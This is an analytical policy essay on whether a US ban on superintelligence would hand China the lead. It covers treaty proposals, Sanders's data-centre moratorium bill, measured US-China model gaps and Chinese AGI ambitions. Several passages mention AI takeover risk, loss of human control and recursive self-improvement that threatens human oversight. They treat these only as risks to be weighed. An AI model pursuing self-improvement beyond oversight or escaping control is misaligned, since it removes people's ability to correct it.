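Leahy and Alfour argue partly that stopping companies from building data centres in America would not work. The companies would spend the money on better algorithms instead. To show how much this can achieve, they cite an estimate by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy that training GPT-2, an early language model, may originally have cost about $43,000, while training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Companies could also use the data centres they already have, or build new ones in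 places such as the United Arab Emirates. Chinese companies would be free to continue, including Alibaba, which Leahy and Alfour say openly aims at superintelligence.

Leahy and Alfour also argue that armies, scientists and ordinary businesses use data centres and today's models for much more than building superintelligence, so a country that gave them up alone would become weaker. They want countries to limit these "precursors" through agreements that take effect only once enough states have joined. Members would monitor one another and punish violations, with measures ranging from export controls and sanctions to self-defence against a country that pursued superintelligence.

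ControlAI says America should not give up the precursors to superintelligence alone. But it thinks it is good for a country to ban superintelligence itself even if no other country does, since an uncontrollable system would threaten the government of whichever country built it. This distinction is difficult to put into law because nobody knows exactly which training run would produce superintelligence, which is why the MIRI draft sets its limits far below that level. An American ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might come too late to stop anyone. One that applied early enough to be useful would also restrict the precursors, which ControlAI does not want America to do alone.

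### A domestic measure: the Sanders moratorium

The China objection fits one proposal much better: the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. From the day it became law, the bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. Its definition covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites that draw more than 20 megawatts and have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware.

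The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly lifted it. The laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth with the public, protect consumers from higher electricity bills, and let local communities reject data centres. None of the conditions concerns what other countries do. The moratorium would begin whether or not China stopped building, and a Chinese breakthrough would not end it.

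The bill would affect other countries only through its section on exports, which would forbid exporting chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI use to any country without laws comparable to those the bill would require in the United States. The bill does not name China, but *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, a press report reproduced by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists China among the countries the export ban would cover. The sponsors went further in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), also from Sanders's office, claiming that the export ban would stop a "global race" to build dangerous AI.

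That claim is too strong. Cutting off American hardware would slow some Chinese developers and make it harder for American companies to escape the moratorium by moving abroad, which was one of ControlAI's worries. But it would not stop China from making its own chips or using those it already has. The export ban would probably apply to many American allies too, since few countries are likely to have laws matching everything on Sanders's list. A foreign government would only need comparable safeguards to qualify for exports, and would not have to halt anything.

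The bill's findings cite Hassabis and Amodei as industry leaders who have supported slowing down. The bill records that Hassabis would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and that Amodei was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. But Sanders left these conditions out of the operative part of his bill.

Even so, the moratorium is a weak example of a superintelligence ban. Companies could keep training models of any capability in their existing data centres. It would mainly affect compute, so it could set America back in ordinary AI without preventing superintelligence. The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report carried by PBS as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June. It had nine Democratic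 co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

### Would a global ban create a dangerous power?

A worldwide agreement would avoid the China objection, but it would make Dean Ball's worry about the body in charge more pressing. In his debate with Tegmark, Ball argued that abstract reasoning can't establish whether superintelligence is safe. Researchers would have to build at least large parts of it and test them under tight restrictions. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do this work, and that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball feared "a global governmental cartel", though he doubted that governments would cooperate well enough to create one.

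This explains a remark by Ball that puzzled some supporters of the statement. In the exchange Mowshowitz recorded, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed it, was surprised because he took the "until" clause as a concession to people like Ball. But a temporary ban, unlike a permanent one, may need an approved builder to do the research that would end it.

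The MIRI draft gives Ball's worry some support. Scher and colleagues list a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously as one possible condition for lifting its restrictions. Until then, two governments would hold vetoes over large-scale AI training everywhere. They admit that officials could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they consider the present course more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the system, with little public oversight. The treaty would at least prevent anyone from having that power while governments worked out how to restrain it.

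Like Tegmark, the writer Scott Alexander thought it was useful for people to declare a shared aim before deciding how to achieve it. He also questioned whether a ban had to take the form Ball imagined, and asked why, even if it did, that would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz also denied that the only options were to build superintelligence as soon as possible or to create a world body with unchecked power. Another respondent observed that governments already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power.

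These replies show that Ball did not prove that a global cartel is inevitable. But they do not describe the alternative in detail, and the worldwide proposal that is detailed would put a council of two governments in charge.

Tegmark offered a more concrete alternative, a regulator like those for drugs, which would require no world body and no legal definition of superintelligence. But Ball expected such a regulator to take on job losses and other grievances as well as catastrophic risks, and thought established industries could then use it to block useful technology. He also thought licensing could make tyranny more likely by leaving a small, protected group in control of the most powerful tools.

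Much of the disagreement between Ball and Tegmark comes from how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at well under 1%, perhaps 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance of humanity losing control at more than 90% if companies could release superintelligence without regulation. Someone who shares Ball's estimate will see little reason to risk creating a powerful new authority of any kind.

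China played a small part in Ball's case. He said that slowing down while others did not would greatly disadvantage America, but he called this a valid point and moved on. When asked later what he feared most, he named tyranny. He said it would be bad if China became the dominant technological power, but "it's not my nightmare scenario".

A ban designed to meet one of the two objections is more exposed to the other. A treaty strong enough to bind China needs inspectors, vetoes and a way to punish cheating, which are the powers that alarm Ball. Separate national regulators would concentrate less power, but an American one could not stop a Chinese company. Critics can fairly raise both objections, but the two seldom apply with full force to the same proposal.

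### From a global call to a national law

Any call for a worldwide ban could still end in a ban that binds only the United States. Congress cannot pass laws for China. If campaigners persuaded the American public and negotiations with Beijing then stalled, legislators would be under pressure to pass a national ban, even though few of the original campaigners wanted one.

The Sanders bill shows how this might happen. Its findings accurately quote the *Statement on Superintelligence* in support of a moratorium on American construction. The statement is vague enough to support either his bill or a treaty with China.

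Under ControlAI's proposal, limits on precursors would begin only once enough countries had joined. This would keep the limits from binding one country alone, but they might never begin. The most informative passage in any bill is therefore the one that sets when its restrictions start. The Sanders moratorium would start on "the date of enactment". A bill meant to bind both the United States and China would have to make its start date depend on China.

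## Measure the lead and how fast a pause would spend it

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. If only the United States paused, Chinese companies could close that gap within a year. Whether they would depends mainly on how fast they could advance without new American models to learn from, which nobody has measured.

### Benchmark indices

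Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines AI models' results on many benchmarks (sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The lag is the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model matching it. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

For 2026, Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly a comparison of Chinese and American models, since Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. In the first months of the year, open-weight models were behind by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. The lag was most likely only four months because the frontier rose unusually fast in early 2026.

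Mowshowitz made the same point in *On Kimi K3* about a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. He estimated that it was at least four months behind, and probably six. He wrote that this was a shorter lag than before, "but the months are denser now". A lag can therefore shrink in months while the gap in ability stays the same or grows.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. In March 2026 the top American model led by 2.7%, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026), citing Stanford University's annual survey of AI. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and at about 3% by October, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper,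 also quoted a dean at Tsinghua University who thought China was only two to three months behind.

Nobody can convert these percentages into months. When a test is too easy for the best models, they all score close to 100% and the gap between them seems to vanish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) itself reports growing doubts about how reliable benchmarks are.

### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, uses harder and partly secret tests. In April 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, and found it about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

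CAISI's method comes from school examinations. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. This reveals differences that an average score would hide. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of moving software from one programming language to another, they scored 44% and 78%. Overall, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4's.

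On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, the same model looked about as good as American models released only two months earlier. DeepSeek's technical paper conceded a longer lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's estimate of eight months is probably the best of these, because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and some of the questions were never public. But CAISI is part of the US government, which is one of the two governments in the race.

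The gap also varies by task. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that Kimi K3 ranked first among models at building web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a research-level mathematics test. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that, in a general ranking based on users' preferences, K3 beat the standard version of an Anthropic model that had been at the frontier only weeks before. Judged by that ranking alone, the American lead would have seemed almost gone.

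Cyberattack ability matters most to the military version of the China objection. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the two best open-weight models, both Chinese, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. It found that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

The two governments then tested Kimi K3 together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The leading American models turned about 20 of them into attacks that take full control of the target, and Kimi K3 turned none. But Kimi K3 completed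 the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous.

### Release dates, hidden models and training compute

The newest figure, based on release dates, is 93 days. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, took that long to match a level set by an American company's closed model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The best American models had improved in the meantime, and K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47 on a separate index, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models.

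*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, explains how both can be true. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the ability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Almost all published lags are backward-looking, because that gap is already known. The effect of a halt depends on the forward-looking gap, which could be longer if the leader has just made a large jump.

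CAISI's trend also leaves out models that companies haven't released publicly, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Including such American models would lengthen the American lead by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate well. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, which could offset some of that increase.

The lead looks much bigger when measured by training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, over 30 times as much as Qwen3-Max from China's Alibaba. Epoch AI labels both figures speculative, and companies now seldom publish enough for better estimates. Compute is also a poor guide to ability. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months after Grok 4, used less than a hundredth of its training compute but scored only about two points lower on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with perhaps an eighth of its compute.

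### What sets China's speed

**Chips and export controls.** Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated that the US had about ten times as much total compute as China in 2025, and thought this gave it a lead of one to two years. The measured lag in Chinese models is shorter than that, so Chinese companies must be making up for part of the compute shortage in other ways.

Until about 2023, Chinese companies could buy most American chips. Washington then restricted exports, and according to Alexander, Chinese developers trained their best-known models mainly on chips they had stockpiled or smuggled in through countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The smuggling has continued. Epoch AI found trade data suggesting that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

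Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much compute America and China would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China with no smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Washington let Nvidia sell China one of its newer chips, the ratio would fall to about two.

Washington then loosened the rules, though not that far. The Trump administration had already let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a deliberately weakened chip, in the summer of 2025. In December, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, and the Commerce Department changed its licensing policy to allow this in January 2026. The H200 is an older design than the chip in the think tank's projection, so H200 sales alone should not lower the ratio as far as two.

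By late November 2026, chip constraints were again holding Chinese developers back. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months and partly blamed export controls. EconoTimes reported that Z.AI, another leading Chinese developer, had expected to release its next model that month but might have to wait until 2027.

An American ban could weaken these controls. Nvidia already lobbies for sales to China, and it would have more reason to if American companies stopped training larger models, because it would lose some of its best customers. A ban that left chip exports to be settled later would probably use up the lead faster.

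China is trying to make its own AI chips, but Alexander expected that to take a decade or more. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a Chinese research academy for information technology, told China Daily that Chinese chips often run on different software systems, so developers already lose time adapting their models to each one.

A company that distils a stronger model can skip much of the work of learning how to make its own model good. Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought it was closer to the frontier in the later stages of training, where a stronger model's answers help most, than in the expensive first stage.

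Distillation can copy only the abilities that appear in the stronger model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may explain Kimi K3's weak cyberattack results. That is plausible, because the public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with attacks, which would leave a Chinese company with few good examples to copy.

**Theft and published research.** Distillation gives a company part of a model's ability, but stealing the weights, the model's trained parameters, would give it all of that ability. If spies copied the best American model on the first day of a halt, the US would lose its lead in models that day, however large the lead had been on benchmarks. Ideas spread even more easily than weights, and Alexander thought that most advances in either country soon reached the other through publication or theft.

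A halt would reduce the flow of new American ideas as well as new models. China has excellent researchers, but Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, told China Daily that the country needs more breakthroughs that start in China and fewer improvements to existing approaches. His comment gives some reason to expect Chinese progress to slow with fewer American advances to build on, but it does not show by how much.

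CFR's analysis suggested in the spring that the American lead might be growing, because American companies were using AI to develop their next models faster. A halt would end that advantage. Chinese companies could keep using their own AI for research, and if that AI improved enough, they might advance faster than the frontier did before the halt.

### China in six months, someone else in a couple of years

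These measurements fit Scher and colleagues' estimate that a Chinese company would take six months to catch up with today's frontier if only America paused. They said it was unclear how long anyone would take to get from there to superintelligence. A Chinese company could therefore overtake the United States and still be years from building superintelligence, and it might not want to build it.

If America and China both stopped, the next competitor could catch up sooner than the estimated couple of years, judging by past results. In Epoch AI's data, the French company Mistral released a model in May 2025 that was about 12 points behind OpenAI's best, or roughly ten months at the usual rate, and only about four points behind the best Chinese models. But that score has a wide margin of error, and Mistral would no longer have new American or Chinese models to learn from. France is an American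 ally, so a ban by "the United States and its allies" would presumably cover it, and countries outside the alliance would struggle to get enough advanced chips.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States leads by seven months and all its companies stop for 12. Progress is easiest to measure in months at the frontier's pace before the halt.

If Chinese companies keep up that pace, they will catch up after seven months and be five months ahead when the 12-month halt ends.

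Now suppose China goes 40% slower because it has no new American models to learn from. In 12 months it makes 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 months of progress. It closes the 7-month gap after 7 ÷ 0.6 = 11.7 months and ends up 0.2 months ahead, which is only about six days.

The table repeats the sum for leads of four and nine months, roughly the ends of the range that most 2026 estimates cover.

| American lead at the start | Position after 12 months, China at full speed | Position after 12 months, China 40% slower |
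|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China 8 months ahead | China 3.2 months ahead |
| 7 months | China 5 months ahead | China 0.2 months ahead |
| 9 months | China 3 months ahead | America 1.8 months ahead |

The 40% slowdown is the least certain input. It is an assumption made for the example, and changing it can reverse the result. With a seven-month lead, a 20% slowdown would leave China 2.6 months ahead, and a 60% slowdown would leave it 2.2 months behind.

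The slowdown might also start late. When the halt began, the best American models would still be better than the Chinese ones, so Chinese companies could keep distilling them until they drew level. If they advanced at full speed for seven months and then slowed by 40% for the other five, they would finish three months ahead. American companies could make the slowdown start sooner by blocking distillation more effectively or by keeping their best models private.

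The length of the halt matters even more. The *Statement on Superintelligence* sets no end date, and the scientific consensus it requires could take far longer than a year. After five years of an American halt, a Chinese industry running 40% slower would be 29 months ahead. Some people who want a slowdown would therefore keep it shorter than the American lead.

This calculation leaves out what happens after the pause ends. America would probably still have more chips and could learn from Chinese models, as China has learned from American ones, so it might regain the lead. But it might also have lost researchers and momentum. A supporter of the China objection would reply that even a few months' advantage could be decisive if China had reached recursive self-improvement by then.

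### Why cheap safety rules tell us little about a ban

Politicians also raise the China objection against much milder measures, where it is weak. Alexander worked out what the safety laws under discussion in 2025 would cost. The laws required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons.

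Two non-profits that did such tests, METR and Apollo Research, had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. He expected OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6, to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the added cost to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. With that 2% added, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

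His figures are rough, and his ten-to-one ratio predates the H200 decision, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Even rules that slowed American progress by 2% for a year would shorten a seven-month lead by about a week.

None of this applies to a full ban. Testing rules make a company pay a little more to train its model, but a ban stops it from training the model at all. Its progress at the frontier then stops, and the country loses a month of its lead for every month that its rival continues at full speed. Alexander himself accepted that Chinese competition would be a relevant objection to rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially, and he noted that most people who want a pause want a mutual one.

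He also thought that some safety rules might lengthen the lead. Stricter security at data centres would make it harder for spies to steal model weights, and chips that reported their location would be harder to smuggle. Chip sales to China worried him far more than testing rules. The think tank projected that these sales could cut America's advantage over China in new compute from between ten and thirty times to about two times. Yet some of the loudest opponents of safety rules supported the sales. A legislator who opposes a 1% testing cost because of China should be much more worried about chip exports.

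## Find out whether China is racing to AGI or spreading applied AI

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about diffusion, which means spreading existing AI into factories, offices, public services and products. But Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as the goal, and during 2026 researchers at other leading Chinese companies spoke openly about AI that improves itself. Premise 3 of the China objection, that China would keep trying to build superintelligence, is therefore better supported for those companies than for the Chinese state.

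### What each reading predicts

One interpretation is that China wants AGI and then superintelligence as much as the leading American companies do, and is behind mainly because it lacks chips. The other is that it expects to gain more from using AI widely than from building the most intelligent model.

| | If China is racing | If China is mainly spreading applied AI |
|---|---|---|
| Official targets | Dates or tests for AGI or superintelligence | Adoption rates for devices, companies and public services |
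| State money | A few enormous training clusters | Factories, robots, shared computing and loans to many companies |
| Foreign chips | Buy as many of the best as possible | Limit imports if that helps Chinese chipmakers |
| Company research | Self-improving AI comes first | Cheap, efficient models and products come first |
| Finished models | Kept secret once they give an advantage | Released for anyone to use |

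Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A company racing to AGI but short of chips would also build efficient models, and a company can release open-weight models simply to win customers.

A third possibility is that China is, as Drexel describes it, an "aggressive fast follower" that stays months behind the American frontier at a fraction of the cost. A fast follower is hard to tell apart from a country that does not care about the frontier, at least until the leader stops.

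### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

China's main policy for spreading applied AI is *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus. The State Council, China's cabinet, released it in August. It covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation, down to specifics such as crop breeding, elder care and the handling of public tenders.

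Its headline adoption targets are for smart devices and AI agents to exceed a penetration rate of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The devices include phones, cars, home appliances and wearables with AI built in, so China could make much of the progress towards these targets as people replace their old ones. Reaching 90% would be weak evidence of how intelligent the best Chinese model was.

The State Council also promises support for new model architectures, more efficient training and very large computing clusters, all of which would help a company trying to build AGI. But the China analyst Matt Sheehan, quoted in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025), observed that the policy does not cite AGI as the driver of the changes it describes and gives frontier AI fairly little attention.

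The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets China's priorities from 2026 to 2030, followed in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. He also found that the plan resembled American policy more than people often assume. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development as well as its use.

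The plan also includes a phrase that many readers translate as AGI. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the forum, noted that the plan encourages companies and researchers to "explore" AGI, alongside AI agents and robots. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

Not everyone accepts "AGI" as the translation of the Chinese phrase 通用人工智能, which can also mean "general-purpose AI". Such AI need not match people at every cognitive task. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one commenter pointed out that the phrase had been in government AI plans since 2017. Another replied that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan. Five-year plans matter more because officials' promotions usually depend on the goals in them.

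Even if the phrase does mean AGI, "explore" is a weak instruction next to a 70% target with a deadline. Officials can show that more factories use AI, but almost any effort would count as exploring. The phrase still matters because researchers and companies can cite it when they ask for money. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the forum, called the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse" but thought it equally telling that they existed at all.

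Most outside analysts of the plans favour the view that China is spreading applied AI rather than racing to AGI. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers aimed to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. GMF's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise found that Beijing was prioritising practical applications instead of focusing exclusively on the frontier. That finding is compatible with China also funding frontier research.

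### Where the money goes

State spending broadly matches the plans. The government's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls for officials to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Chinese banks are also lending more to technology companies. Triolo reported that some were aiming for about 30% growth in loans to innovative companies, and that loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan (roughly $500 billion) by the end of 2025. Those loans cover all kinds of technology, but lending spread across so many borrowers is poorly suited to funding one giant training run.

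Provincial governments have similar priorities. On 8 October 2026, the Communist Party secretary of Guangdong, China's largest provincial economy, visited the technology company Tencent to promote the use of its models on production lines (ChinaTechNews, *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI as Tencent Recruits 28-Year-Old Ex-OpenAI Scientist*, 2026). Officials want to use the province's factories as a testing ground.

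The Chinese state is trying to waste less computing capacity. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explained in the DigiChina forum that local governments had rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without enough demand or electricity. The new plan gives central planners more control over where local governments build, and a national network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity. About 28% of Chinese computing takes place in the cloud by one estimate, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, so many Chinese organisations still keep scarce AI chips in small, inefficient facilities. The plan also proposes to look into building extremely large AI clusters, the item most useful for a race to AGI.

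Some of the money spent on spreading AI buys very little. Afra, who blogs as afraw, spent five weeks in China in August and September 2025 and came across a "DeepSeek AI air conditioner" that looked like any other, as well as a smart mirror that checked whether people had applied their sunscreen evenly. She concluded that such products existed to satisfy policy directives and funding requirements. A professor at a vast, half-empty AI campus in Shanghai told her, "It's just real estate." High adoption figures may therefore overstate how much China is gaining from AI. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank MERICS warns that embracing AI so completely does not guarantee success.

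The gap between the two countries is much wider in private spending. Four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, have announced AI spending of $650 billion for 2026, according to *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), a Brookings commentary by Kyle Chan, who also gave the congressional testimony. He cites a projection that total American spending on AI computing infrastructure will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029.

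Alibaba, which has one of the largest programmes in China, is spending 380 billion yuan, or about $52 billion, over three years. That averages about $17 billion a year. The four American companies are spending an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026, around nine times as much. The comparison is rough because Alibaba set its budget in 2025 and promised to add to it, and because much of the spending in both countries pays for serving customers rather than training better models.

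China's whole AI industry is also small by this standard. Guangdong's core AI industry was worth just over 300 billion yuan ($42 billion) in 2025, about a quarter of the national total. That implies a national total of around $170 billion, roughly a quarter of what the four American companies plan to spend in one year. Industry size and investment are different measures, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. But it is consistent with the projections of new compute for 2026, which also show America far ahead.

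### What Chinese companies say they want

The clearest evidence that China is racing to AGI is a speech by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), Wu said that AGI now seemed inevitable and would be only a beginning. He said AI would go on to become superintelligence, surpassing human cognition and able to improve itself.

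Wu described three stages. In the first, models learned from text on the internet. In the second, which he thought had already begun, they use tools and write code to carry out tasks that people set. In the third, they surpass people. Wu thought this would require direct access to raw data from the physical world and the ability to learn for themselves. Models would build their own training infrastructure, improve the flow of data and redesign their own architectures. Wu presented this recursive self-improvement as a goal to work towards.

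The speech surprised people who follow Chinese technology. Afra, who was in the audience, had previously written that Chinese technologists talked about AGI constantly without believing in it. She called Wu's speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. In October 2025, NBC News consulted Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist at CSET, for an article about Alibaba's new position. CSET's notice about the article, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), describes it as a challenge to the common view that China focuses only on practical applications.

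But Wu also had a commercial reason to promote superintelligence. Alibaba runs China's largest cloud business, and superintelligence would need a great deal of cloud computing. He told the audience that only five or six giant cloud platforms might survive worldwide, and that AI output would become the electricity of the future. On the same day, Alibaba released Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI estimates took a small fraction of the compute used to train Grok 4. Wu also expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. That is growth of about 26% a year, which is fast for most industries but slow for one trying to reach superintelligence before America.

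Wu's argument also weakens the contrast between racing to AGI and spreading applied AI. If models need raw data from cars, factories and laboratories to surpass people, spreading AI through the economy is part of building superintelligence. A country could collect that data while following AI Plus exactly as written. But nobody has shown that superintelligence requires such data, and American companies have made rapid progress without it.

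DeepSeek is the other well-known exception. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Wu among the few leading figures in Chinese AI who emphasise AGI. Chan thinks most Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars and robots.

That description seems less complete after 2026, because interest in self-improvement has spread. At a state-backed technology forum in Beijing in March, Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's AI model, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the following year. She told the audience, which included senior policymakers, that there was already a practical way to achieve it (Chow, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026). In September, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a report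 that sets out five stages towards AI that improves without human intervention (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026).

Tang Jie, the Tsinghua computer scientist who co-founded Z.AI, went further in November. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that he called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. Z.AI may have to delay its next model for lack of chips, so it is in a poor position to pursue self-improvement soon.

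Tencent fits both readings. In June its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, said he wanted to build a long-term organisation in China based on AGI. Caijing's *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026) reports his view that such an organisation needs to balance basic model training, useful products and exploration of new research methods. Yao thought the methods for building AI were now mature and that the hard part was choosing good problems to solve. 黄's *姚顺雨首次亮相腾讯大会* (2026) reports that he compared the present to the 1970s, when the personal computer had just appeared. He probably would not have chosen that comparison if he expected superintelligence within a couple of years. Four months later, Yao sat beside Tencent's chairman at the meeting with Guangdong's party secretary about AI in factories.

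These statements are evidence of ambition, which is easy to express. Chinese executives, like American ones, talk about AGI to attract investors and researchers. But the objection might hold even if only one well-funded Chinese company is sincere.

### The dispute over a state AGI project

The case that China is racing to AGI would be much stronger if its government were running its own AGI project, with chips, money and scientists under central control. China ran a centralised campaign like this to develop nuclear weapons and a space programme, and its leaders still invoke it by name as "two bombs, one satellite".

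An online collection called *Comprehensive up to date resources* quotes a 2025 debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China is racing to AGI. The believer argued that DeepSeek's success had brought more high-level meetings, policy signals and investment. The sceptic argued that Xi Jinping had praised national mobilisation in general terms but had not applied it to AGI, and that there were no signs of a "whole nation" effort to pool resources. After DeepSeek's success, companies mostly put its model into existing products.

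The debate began before the Five-Year Plan, which offers a little more evidence that China is racing to AGI. Besides the phrase about AGI and the possible giant clusters, the plan includes a general intelligence system modelled on the brain in its list of brain research projects. But this is one of dozens of scientific projects in the plan, including deep-sea drilling and asteroid missions, and it has no obvious connection to the language models that lead the field.

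The most recent broad assessment is *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by CNAS, an American security think tank. It finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and might never do so. CNAS considers four interpretations of China's behaviour and thinks the truth is a messy mixture of them all.

A secret Chinese state project is possible, but it would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, and China's leading companies are visibly short of them. A project large enough to matter would therefore be hard to hide. There is little published evidence that a Chinese state project is already close to superintelligence.

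The Chinese government could end up funding AGI without a project of its own. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the plan gives leading companies "greater autonomy" to choose technical approaches and spend money on state-funded projects. If those companies prefer AGI to factory software, they could put some public money into it even if no official ever set it as a goal. Murphy added that the plan is vague about how this would work.

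### Is the restraint a choice?

China's reason for restraint matters more to the China objection than the restraint itself. If China chose applied AI because it expects to gain more from it, it might keep doing so while America stopped, but if it is only short of chips, it would speed up once it had enough.

Chinese AI companies really are short of compute. Chan thinks American export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for them to match their American rivals' compute. Moonshot had to stop taking new paying customers for Kimi K3, and *Nathan Goes to China #3*, a September 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, cites this as a case where the chip shortage did limit a company. Even Yao, who praised small, efficient models, qualified that praise by saying they might be worth more "in today's China".

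China's chip shortage might not last through an American halt, which could weaken export controls and would give Chinese chips time to improve. The food-delivery company Meituan has already trained a large model on Chinese chips. It would be unwise to rely on the shortage during a halt of many years.

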